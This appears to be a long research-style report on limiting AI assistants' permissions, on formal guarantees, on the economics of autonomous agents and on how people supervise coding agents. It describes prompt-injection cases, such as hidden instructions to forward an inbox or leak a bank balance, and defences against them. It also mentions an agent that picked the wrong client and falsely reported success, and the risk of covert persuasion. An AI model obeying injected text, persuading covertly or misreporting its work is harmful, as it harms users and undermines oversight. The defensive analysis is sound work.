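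Only the limit on long plans conflicts seriously with usefulness, now that models can finish tasks that take a person a week. The conflict is smaller if the limit applies to consequences rather than working time. An assistant could then spend a night comparing advertisements for 400 flats and produce a shortlist, because reading them doesn't commit the user to anything. The limit would still apply to writing to the 400 landlords.

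Users lose nothing if an assistant can't covertly persuade them, but this ability is the hardest to remove. Designers can prevent an assistant from copying itself by denying it access to its own files. But every assistant has to use words, and words are enough to persuade someone covertly, so designers have to rely on training and testing to prevent it.

### Design choices

The simplest limit on an assistant is a fixed list of tools, but these lists are often much too long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. One common kind of access key lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can reach.

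Developers can also restrict what a tool can do without removing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits on the recipient or amount of each action and on how much data a tool returns to the model. A mail tool, for example, might send only to addresses the user has written to before. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that such fine control remains uncommon.

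*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design that separates planning from execution, so the model that proposes an action cannot carry it out. A separate program checks the proposal against fixed rules, another program executes it, and a fourth component keeps records. Each approval works once, and only for one exact command. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time against an agent without these protections and 7.7% against the full system. Adding a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach, accounted for the final drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The system also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions, which would annoy anyone who used it daily.

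A stricter version sets the plan before the assistant reads anything untrustworthy. In CaMeL, a system described in *SPA* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model reads mail and web pages but cannot change that program. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's last message. The program finds the message, extracts the address and sends the report. A hidden instruction in the message to forward the whole inbox cannot add a step to the program. The message could still supply a false address, so the software has to check the recipient too.

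A fixed plan also cannot use what the assistant learns along the way. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that this makes these designs less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its approach. A fixed plan works well for paying a bill but not for organising a house move.

Limits on money and time contain the damage from a mistake even when nobody notices it. An assistant with a prepaid balance of €50 can lose at most €50, and a permission that expires at midnight cannot be used the next day. Spending limits have to apply to totals, because a rule that allows any payment under €20 also allows a hundred such payments. *Formal Skill* (2026) notes a similar gap in many tool systems, which check the form of each action but leave the order of actions and their side effects to written instructions or other software.

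Confirmation is most valuable before actions that people cannot undo. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) suggests showing the user a preview of each change and requiring stronger confirmation for bulk actions. Deleting 3,000 messages should take more than the single click that deletes one. Designers can also make more actions reversible. If emails go out after a ten-minute delay, the user can withdraw a mistaken one, and the assistant can ask for confirmation less often.

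Memory saves the user from repeating things, but it also allows one bad message to affect later tasks. If the assistant stores new bank details for the user's accountant from a fraudulent email, it may misdirect a payment months later. Developers can clear the memory after each task, or keep only notes that the user can read and correct. Clearing everything is safer, but the user then has to repeat routine details, such as which train they take each week.

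Aguirre's composite systems replace one general system with several small components. One component might read mail without being able to send it, and another might pay bills without seeing any mail, so a fault in either does less damage. But the components have to exchange information to be useful, and one could pass a false bank account number to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

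### An assistant with access to mail, calendar and bank

Suppose a self-employed translator gives an assistant access to her mail, calendar and bank account. A reasonable set of rules might look like this.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise ordinary mail | Free | It changes nothing |
| Read messages with login codes or password-reset links | Impossible | These could give the assistant control of other accounts, including the bank account |
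| Draft a reply | Free | Nobody else sees it yet |
| Send a message | Needs approval | It may make a promise or reveal something private |
| Archive a message | Free | She can restore it |
| Delete mail permanently | Impossible | She could not restore it, and archiving is nearly always enough |
| Set up automatic forwarding | Impossible | Private mail would keep leaving after the task ended |
| Add a private calendar entry | Free | She can remove it |
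| Invite people, or accept or cancel a meeting | Needs approval | It affects other people and commits her time |
| Read the bank balance and recent payments | Free | The assistant needs them to match invoices |
| Pay a saved payee, up to €500 a day in total | Needs approval | She may not get the money back |
| Pay more than €500 a day, add a payee or take out a loan | Impossible | A mistake could be very expensive, so she does this herself in the bank's app |
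| Change its own permissions or limits | Impossible | Every other rule would become optional |

An action should count as impossible for the assistant only if the bank or mail service would refuse the request. Instructing the assistant not to make the request is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may misunderstand the instruction or follow a conflicting one in an email.

On Friday an invoice for €240 arrives from her accountant. The assistant finds it, matches it to a meeting in her calendar, confirms that the account number is the one saved at her bank and prepares the payment. She sees the name, amount and account number next to the invoice, and approves the payment. If the invoice had given a new account number, the assistant would have had to stop, and she would have added the payee herself, ideally after phoning the accountant. That takes a few minutes, but it protects her from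 a common fraud in which criminals send a convincing invoice with their own bank details.

Actions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to open a link that includes the user's bank balance in its address. Reading the balance is harmless, and so is opening most links, but doing both here would send the balance to a stranger. A careful designer would therefore block outside links during any task in which the assistant has read the bank account.

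These rules preserve most of the benefit, since finding, matching and drafting take up much of the time in office work. Even if she approved every payment without looking, the assistant could pay out no more than €3,500 a week, and only to people she had chosen. But she cannot go away for a month and leave the assistant to run the business.

### An experiment with typed action contracts

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested similar limits in business software for managing clients, tasks and invoices. Their system uses a typed action contract for each thing the software can do on request, such as creating a client. The contract specifies the content and format of the request, who may make it, how the software checks it and which code carries it out. The model can fill in and submit requests, but it cannot invent new kinds or change the database directly.

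The test had 25 tasks of seven kinds. Some were routine. Others involved an action the user was not allowed to perform, missing information, several clients with the same first name, a sequence of actions, records from another workspace (a separate area of the software), or an action the developers had not yet made available to the model.

Sohail and Haider ran each task once with all the limits on and once with three of them off: hiding actions the user may not perform, checking requests before execution, and asking a person to approve sensitive work. The contracts and the business software's own security checks stayed on. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For comparison, they added figures for manual work, taking the times from industry benchmarks.

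| | Manual work | With all limits | With three limits off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe actions carried out | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | 81 seconds | about 6 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

The model with more freedom was slightly faster but failed more often. In one task, a user asked the model to update John's phone number, but three clients were called John. With the limits on, the software returned all three names and the user picked one. With them off, the model chose the wrong John and reported success. The software's ordinary security could not catch the mistake, because the user was allowed to edit clients and the request was correctly filled in.

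The limits also helped the model correct itself. When asked to create a client called Acme, it left out the email address and phone number. The checking step returned a list of the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without that step, the model received only a message that the software had failed to create the client, and it guessed values until the third attempt worked.

The six-task difference came entirely from three of the seven kinds of task. With the limits on, the model completed three of the four tasks with ambiguous names and two of the three with a sequence of actions. With them off, it completed none of either kind. It also completed all six routine tasks with the limits on and five with them off. The two versions did equally well on the other 12 tasks.

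This shows that good checks can help a weak model, but not that freedom itself causes failure. Switching off the checks also removed the error messages, and switching off approval removed the pause between steps. The model then sent all the steps of each multi-step task in quick succession, and every one of those tasks failed. A system with the same freedom but with clear error messages and sensible pacing might have done much better.

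The safety result is also uncertain, because a system that acted unsafely in 11% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 25 without an unsafe action. The test therefore cannot distinguish a rate of zero from the 8% observed with the limits off. Sohail and Haider reply that some of their protections are guaranteed by design, because a model cannot request an action that the software does not offer. That is true of permissions and separate workspaces, but not of choosing the right client, which is where both unsafe actions happened. Even with all the limits on, the system asked for clarification in only three of the four ambiguous cases.

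Limits also take work to build. The test used only six contracts, and a mistake in one made the software reject five requests in a row until the developers fixed it.

### Whether stronger models would change the result

A leading 2026 model would probably complete most of the 25 tasks with or without the limits. It would leave out fewer fields, recover better from a vague error message and wait for one step to finish before starting the next. The limits' advantage in completed tasks would shrink, and might disappear, so the time spent on checks and approvals would matter more by comparison.

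A stronger model would not entirely solve the case of the three Johns. It might work out the right one from earlier messages, but if nothing in the records shows which John the user meant, it would still have to ask. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a request can be valid in form and still go against something the user wanted but never said. Users will also trust a stronger model with larger tasks, so its mistakes, though rarer, may do more harm.

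Tests with newer models suggest that limits need not make an agent much less useful. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes software that gives an agent only the permissions needed for the current request and enforces them outside the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in either of two standard tests. Across the models tested, performance under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of unrestricted agents' performance. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence, as real attackers would.

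How a developer presents the permitted actions also matters. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, gave six models the same permitted actions either as structured tools or as text commands. One model, Qwen3-14B, scored 36.6 points lower with structured tools in a simulated household but 4.9 points higher with them in a simulated shop. Results for one set of contracts may therefore not carry over to another model or task.

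### Collaboration before autonomy

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang et al., 2025) argues that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before trying to build fully autonomous ones. People can catch invented facts, clarify vague requests and take responsibility for the outcome. Clarification helped in the client software, where a single question was enough to find the right John.

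As models become more reliable, the argument about invented facts weakens, but the argument about responsibility holds because a more accurate agent still has no legal duty to anyone. But holding a person responsible is fair only if that person had a real chance to notice the mistake.

Zou and colleagues admit that researchers rarely measure how much time and effort collaboration demands of people. Many studies use a language model in place of the human partner, so they don't measure this. Sohail and Haider do count the tasks in which a person had to step in, about a third, but they report time per action only for the routine tasks.

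Zou and colleagues want collaboration to come first, while Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject the idea that AI could ever do without oversight. They accept systems that pursue goals people have set and adapt to changing conditions, but object to AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A bounded assistant fits both positions, but for Zou and colleagues it could be a step towards more independent AI.

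### Formal guarantees

Tests can show that an assistant has behaved well so far, but *Keep the Future Human* also calls for guarantees wherever AI acts on its own. It defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe that probability. Engineers already produce such figures for other safety-critical equipment, such as the average time between failures. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can bring the chance of some failures close to zero, beginning with simple properties such as a person's ability to shut the system down.

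The translator's daily limit shows how such a proof works. Let *L* be the limit, *s* the amount already spent that day and *x* the next payment, which must be positive. The payment program allows the payment only if

*s* + *x* ≤ *L*

and then replaces *s* with *s* + *x*. At the start of the day *s* is zero, which is within the limit. If *s* is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the program either refuses the payment or has just confirmed that the new total is acceptable. The total therefore never exceeds *L*, however many requests the model makes and whatever its reasons for making them. Nobody has to understand the model to trust this conclusion.

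The conclusion holds only if every payment goes through this program and the program finishes one request before it starts the next. If two requests for €300 arrive together and the program checks both before recording either, it will approve both, even though together they exceed a €500 limit. *PACE* (2026), which proves properties of a more elaborate permission system, assumes among other things that the system applies every required check and that its description of each action covers all the action's real effects. The proof for the payment program also doesn't cover whether the payments went to the right people.

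Proofs about ordinary software advanced quickly in 2026, largely because AI can now write them. Many use Lean, a programming language for writing both software and proofs that a computer checks. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that an almost fully automated process produced more than 1,200 checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

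These proofs do not cover everything a program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test that ran a proved version of zlib on unusual inputs. The zlib code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to results quoted on jmason.ie (2026). But the test revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct.

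The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a short bogus proof because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. Because such errors can happen, important proofs are worth checking with several independently written checkers, which already exist for Lean.

Proofs about the AI models themselves are much further off. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. One obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can write a formula for "don't offend my best client" the way they can for the translator's spending limit.

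The British research agency ARIA is funding work on harder cases through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which is meant to develop mathematical models of the world, precise specifications and proofs that a computer can check. Such a proof would show that a controller meets its specification in ARIA's chosen model of the world, so it would be only as good as that model. Known physical laws provide a basis for modelling an electricity grid, but not a family argument. In its new statement of the programme's aims, ARIA says that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

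Proofs can cover a personal assistant's payment limit, list of tools and off-switch, but not the quality of its advice. They suit a bounded assistant better than an autonomous one, because more of the bounded assistant's safety depends on simple rules outside the model. Users have to rely on testing for the rest, and testing can also find faults in the rules. Jing's tests found four programming errors in the protective software that a design review had missed.

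### Turning a passive model into an agent

These limits all apply to a product, not to the model inside it. A language model produces text, and other software turns that text into actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) calls this software the action interface. A programmer can write a simple one that turns the model into an agent, as with Bengio's Scientist AI. The model may have come from an assistant that never acted without permission, but the new program has no such rule.

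Many people run AI agents on their own computers. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenClaw, a free program for doing this, and the programs based on it became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The *Singapore Consensus* also cites a Huawei Cloud warning that OpenClaw runs directly on the computer with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine.

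Developers could try to train models that are hard to use this way. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. Both would make an assistant less useful, because people want help with tasks like planning a holiday or working out which form to send next. People can also retrain a model they have downloaded. Even good training may not carry over from chatbots to agents, because the same models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents.

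Putting the limits in the services an agent has to use is more practical. A bank can refuse to let an agent add a payee, whichever model or program the agent runs on, but the bank has to know that it is dealing with an agent. The *Singapore Consensus* describes proposals for agents to carry their own credentials instead of posing as the user. These credentials would show whom an agent acts for and what it may do.

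This protects the translator only if she uses those credentials. If she gives OpenClaw her own password and login codes, the bank sees an ordinary customer, and the assistant can do anything she can. She may be tempted to do that if the bounded assistant interrupts her too often.

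## What an economy gives up by stopping at assistants

With a bounded assistant, the translator spends a few minutes on approvals and can't leave her business running while she is away. A whole economy could lose much more, because people can direct only so much work. Economists have tried to estimate that loss, and some of them also doubt that autonomous AI would leave most people better off, even if it made the economy far bigger.

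### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI systems also work on their own, at least as well as people, and firms can keep adding more of them. Sytsma presents these as the two ends of the range of possible outcomes, not as forecasts.

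In Tool World, a year's output *Y* is

*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × (*A* × *L*<sub>H</sub>)<sup>1−*α*</sup>

*K* is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L*<sub>H</sub> is the number of human workers. The exponent *α*, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Only people count as labour. In Agent World, AI workers count too:

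*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup> × (*A* × (*L*<sub>H</sub> + *ω* × *L*<sub>AI</sub>))<sup>1−*α*</sup>

*L*<sub>AI</sub> is the number of AI workers, and *ω* is how much each of them produces compared with a person, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10.

The human workforce grows with the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% a year by 2045. The number of AI workers depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys, so it can grow far faster. If a country with 100 million workers added 100 million AI workers, each as productive as a person, output would rise by about 57% before anyone built a new factory.

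AI also speeds up the research that improves technology. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people. Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
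| Mean growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1.03 times | 3.68 times |
| Average output in 2045, compared with Tool World | 1 | 3.55 times |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Sytsma describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's at different points in the text, but the results table supports 3.6.

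Even that figure is higher than the average growth advantage implies, since 3.8 points a year for 20 years gives a ratio of only 1.038<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.1. The average ratio is higher because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs raise it a great deal. For example, if Agent World grew 2.6 points faster in nine runs out of ten and 14.6 points faster in the tenth, its average advantage would be 3.8 points. Its economy would end up 1.7 times as large in the nine runs and about 15 times as large in the tenth, for an average of 3.0.

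In Sytsma's more extreme runs, Agent World's output is several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would add 1 to the average ratio across all 1,000 runs. The median is a better guide to a typical run, and at the median, Agent World's economy is about 1.7 times as large by 2045.

Tool World outperformed Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year, when computing power was scarce and the agents were inefficient. Sytsma's equations also give human researchers no boost from AI tools in Agent World, so an Agent World with few agents loses that boost and gains little from the agents.

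### What the model assumes

The model leaves out most of the reasons people give for stopping at tools. It assumes that AI in Agent World is safe and does what people want, that displaced workers cost the economy nothing, and that nobody resists the change politically. It also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so no work has to wait for a person. If some steps did need a person, they would limit how much AI could speed up the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts.

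Sytsma estimates a much smaller gain from AI in Tool World. Growth in that scenario depends on population size and new ideas, and AI tools directly help only researchers. An assistant that let every nurse, builder and clerk finish work sooner would add nothing to output unless it led to a discovery. This is a large part of why AI makes Tool World only 3% richer by 2045 than a world without AI. If assistants made the average worker 30% more productive, the same production function would give about 19% more output, even with no extra capital. The model therefore probably overstates what an economy gives up by stopping at assistants as good as today's.

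The gap also depends on how much of the research AI does. In runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth improved only slightly. Where they made up more than 90%, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 was more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points a year, depending on the passage. A compromise in which agents do some of the research would therefore capture little of the gain. The largest gains require AI to do nearly all of it, probably including the closed loop of AI research that even Narayanan wants to regulate.

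### Setting the gains against a catastrophe

Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045. The lower figure, about $32 trillion for the United States, is for very cautious planners, who give less weight to a small chance of extraordinary wealth. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

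Anyone who puts a probability on catastrophe can use these figures. Let *p* be the extra probability of catastrophe from building autonomous agents instead of tools. Let *V* be the loss from the catastrophe and *B* the benefits forgone, both in years of current GDP. Tools are the better choice when

*p* × *V* > *B*

| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even probability, counting gains to 2045 | Break-even probability if the growth gap continues |
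|---|---|---|
| 10 years of GDP | 12% to 28% | 24% to 77% |
| 100 years of GDP | 1.2% to 2.8% | 2.4% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 years of GDP | 0.12% to 0.28% | 0.24% to 0.77% |

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, over 100 times the country's yearly output per person. By that standard, a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost at least 100 years of GDP, without counting future generations. Someone who accepts this figure should choose tools if they think agents add a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and agents if they think the added chance is 0.5%. At 5%, the choice depends on how long the growth gap lasts and how cautious the person is.

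The probability *p* has to be the difference in risk between building agents and stopping at tools. People can misuse tools as well, and a country that stops at tools may still suffer if another country builds agents, so *p* is smaller than the total risk from agents.

Delaying agents costs less than giving them up altogether. Sytsma estimates that letting agents start to multiply one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run. This is somewhat too high because it includes the 2% or so of annual growth that would have happened anyway. Without that growth, the figure is nearer 40%. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years of GDP, Aguirre's case for waiting therefore requires each year of delay to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points.

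### Who receives the income

GDP doesn't measure how income is distributed. Sytsma doesn't address this, but it can be partly worked out from the production function. If AI multiplied the total supply of labour by ten while capital and technology stayed the same, output would be about 4.5 times as large, but people's wages would fall by about 55%. New investment and better technology would push wages back up, but people would still earn only 6.5% of all income through their work, compared with 65% in Tool World, and the rest would go to the owners of AI and other capital.

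Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which uses a 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, also finds that the effect on workers depends on the speed of growth. If AI raises US growth to about twice the normal rate by 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than any in history, society is far wealthier but knowledge workers have worse pay and prospects. Sytsma's median Agent World grows 4.6% a year, a little over twice the normal rate.

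In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers who lose their wages would also lose power. He distinguishes augmentation, in which AI lets people do things they could not do before, from automation, in which AI does the work in their place. Workers can insist on a share of what they help produce as long as the firm needs them, and they lose that leverage once it replaces them. A government could in principle support them from the profits of automation, but their income would then depend on whoever controlled the technology.

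Brynjolfsson calls this position the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by how well they imitate people. He compares it to free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. As the winners gained power, they broke that agreement.

He also thinks augmentation creates more wealth than automation does. In his thought experiment, Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, builds machines that do every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks get unlimited pots, tunics and cart repairs, but their health and living standards stay far below modern ones, because most of the wealth created since then has come from new goods and services.

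That is a good argument against machines that only copy existing work. But the AI in Agent World also does research, as real AI did in mathematics in autumn 2026. A Daedalus whose machines could discover antibiotics would have made the Greeks far healthier. Brynjolfsson's argument about power holds up against this objection much better than his argument about wealth. However, he wants to remove the incentives that favour automation rather than slow technology down, which is a much milder proposal than Aguirre's ban on AGI.

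### When a tool helps workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call AI pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Keeping people involved is not enough to meet this standard. They then divide technologies into five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Workers' share of income |
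|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Hardly changes |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls | Falls |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics give electricians new systems to install | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on sensor lets a technician check blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Unclear |

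Only task-creating technology passes their test without qualification. A tool that only makes electricians faster can lower their pay if the price of installing cable falls by more than the amount of work rises.

A bounded assistant can keep people in control and still leave some of them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through a hard-hat camera and tells an untrained person what to do. This reverses the roles in a bounded assistant, since the AI makes the decisions and the person carries them out, and airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The AMT Assistant is a bounded assistant. It recommends tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who judges whether to follow them. It makes mechanics better at their work, but it also helps novices compete with experienced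 colleagues. AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, and it threatens nobody's job because almost no one does that work yet.

Even simple technology can bring real benefits. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into a building, so couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments, who tended to have more experience, then outperformed the others.

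The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, shares Acemoglu and colleagues' aim of more equal incomes but complains that their paper leaves him unsure what pro-worker AI is. They describe an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and compare it with the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, but they call only the cleaners' assistant potentially pro-worker, because the employers' intentions differ. Gans has a point, since an official could hardly approve or ban software on that basis. Brynjolfsson accepts this difficulty and prefers broad incentives, such as taxing income from labour and capital equally.

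A harder problem is how long people will remain useful partners to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better with people than without them in most jobs, largely because it makes mistakes. An automatic system has to be almost flawless, while a tool like a stethoscope only has to help the doctor. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

New tasks may not help workers either. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940, which is the best evidence that new work replaces old. But earlier machines, such as looms, could not learn new occupations. If AI can learn a new occupation as quickly as people can, firms may automate it from the start.

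### Why companies may automate too much

A firm can profit from automation that makes society poorer. Suppose a skilled team produces €10 million a year and earns €4 million because the firm cannot manage without them, though they would earn only €2.5 million elsewhere. An AI system that costs €2.5 million a year could replace them but would produce only €9 million. The firm's profit would rise from €6 million to €6.5 million, while the workers would lose €1.5 million, leaving society €1 million a year worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at work that pays more than its workers could earn elsewhere. Firms in conflict with a union have a further reason to make workers easier to replace.

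Taxes also favor replacing workers. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the business with employees pays payroll tax, and its employees pay income tax as well. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A firm that trains people to work with AI also risks losing them to a competitor, a risk it doesn't face with software it has bought.

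Managers also find automation easier than augmentation. They can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving, but augmentation often means redesigning the whole job. Brynjolfsson gives the example of Amazon, which succeeded by changing how people find and buy books, not by putting robot cashiers in bookshops.

Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Acemoglu and two other economists say the leading AI firms have built their business around selling it, and that much of the field regards AGI as its highest goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build a better tool for electricians in the meantime. The economists propose nine remedies, including public investment in AI for teachers and health workers, a more balanced tax code, stronger competition and legal protection for the expertise that workers supply to AI systems.

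### Augmentation and automation in 2026

The most detailed figures on actual use come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. The company counts a conversation with Claude as automated if the user hands over a complete task, such as translating a document, and adds little beyond corrections. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user learns something, develops the work with Claude or gets feedback on it.

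The balance between augmentation and automation has shifted back and forth. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations on the Claude website in January 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Later that year automation overtook it, and Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations delegating a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic's figures show augmentation ahead again by November, 52% to 45%. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

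People delegate more when the product encourages it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code, a coding agent, with the company's chat and office products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat or office product but a single prompt in Claude Code. The AI had more autonomy in Claude Code sessions even when the products used the same model.

People took a larger part in the most valuable work, exchanging about 1.5 times as many messages with Claude in tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as in tasks from the worst-paid third. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, more than half hoped AI would work alongside people in meaningful jobs, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, perhaps because people who are enthusiastic about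 AI delegate more.

Categories such as augmentation do not measure what happens to jobs. If a shopkeeper spends an hour improving a translation with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even though a professional translator may have lost a commission.

Evidence suggests that firms are cutting hiring before they cut staff. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They often got the most value from AI by reorganising jobs around it, as Brynjolfsson would expect. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. It also cites a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank that found hiring for such jobs weakening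 before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not have started the decline.

A company that insisted on human review of everything its AI agents produced would have to give up some of their output or hire more people to read it. At Anthropic, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative, and giving a smaller share of its technical openings to junior staff. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week, and they build tools to monitor the agents instead.

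## What users ask for and what companies gain

Many of Anthropic's customers, like its staff, no longer check everything their agents do, and their choices influence how often the next version of a product stops to ask. A bounded assistant will last only if people want one and someone can make money selling it.

### How programmers supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code, but it could see only single actions by agents that other businesses had built on Claude, and it sampled about a million of these. Claude classified the material because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

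Claude Code at that time asked users to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, unless they chose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

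The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early autumn 2025, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than about 25 minutes. About three months later, that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it then fell slightly. The threshold rose steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when it needs redirecting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the same figures, noting that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

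A rough calculation supports the sceptics. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a session would be

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 19% for a newcomer, and 1 − 0.91<sup>4</sup> ≈ 31% for an experienced user.

About seven in ten of the experienced users' sessions would then finish without an interruption. The data cannot distinguish users who watched closely and saw nothing wrong from users who weren't watching.

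In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to correct Claude or supply missing technical details, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons for interrupting. People mostly interrupt to steer the work towards what they want, which is a form of control but provides little evidence of whether they would catch a serious mistake.

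The later study, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, better supports Anthropic's reading. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, so the people who delegated most per instruction were often the best able to judge the result. But Claude also took more actions, about 16 per turn, when users left the planning to it, so a long run can reflect either a user's confidence or their indifference.

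Claude contributed to its own supervision by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Such questions help only if the model recognises when it is unsure.

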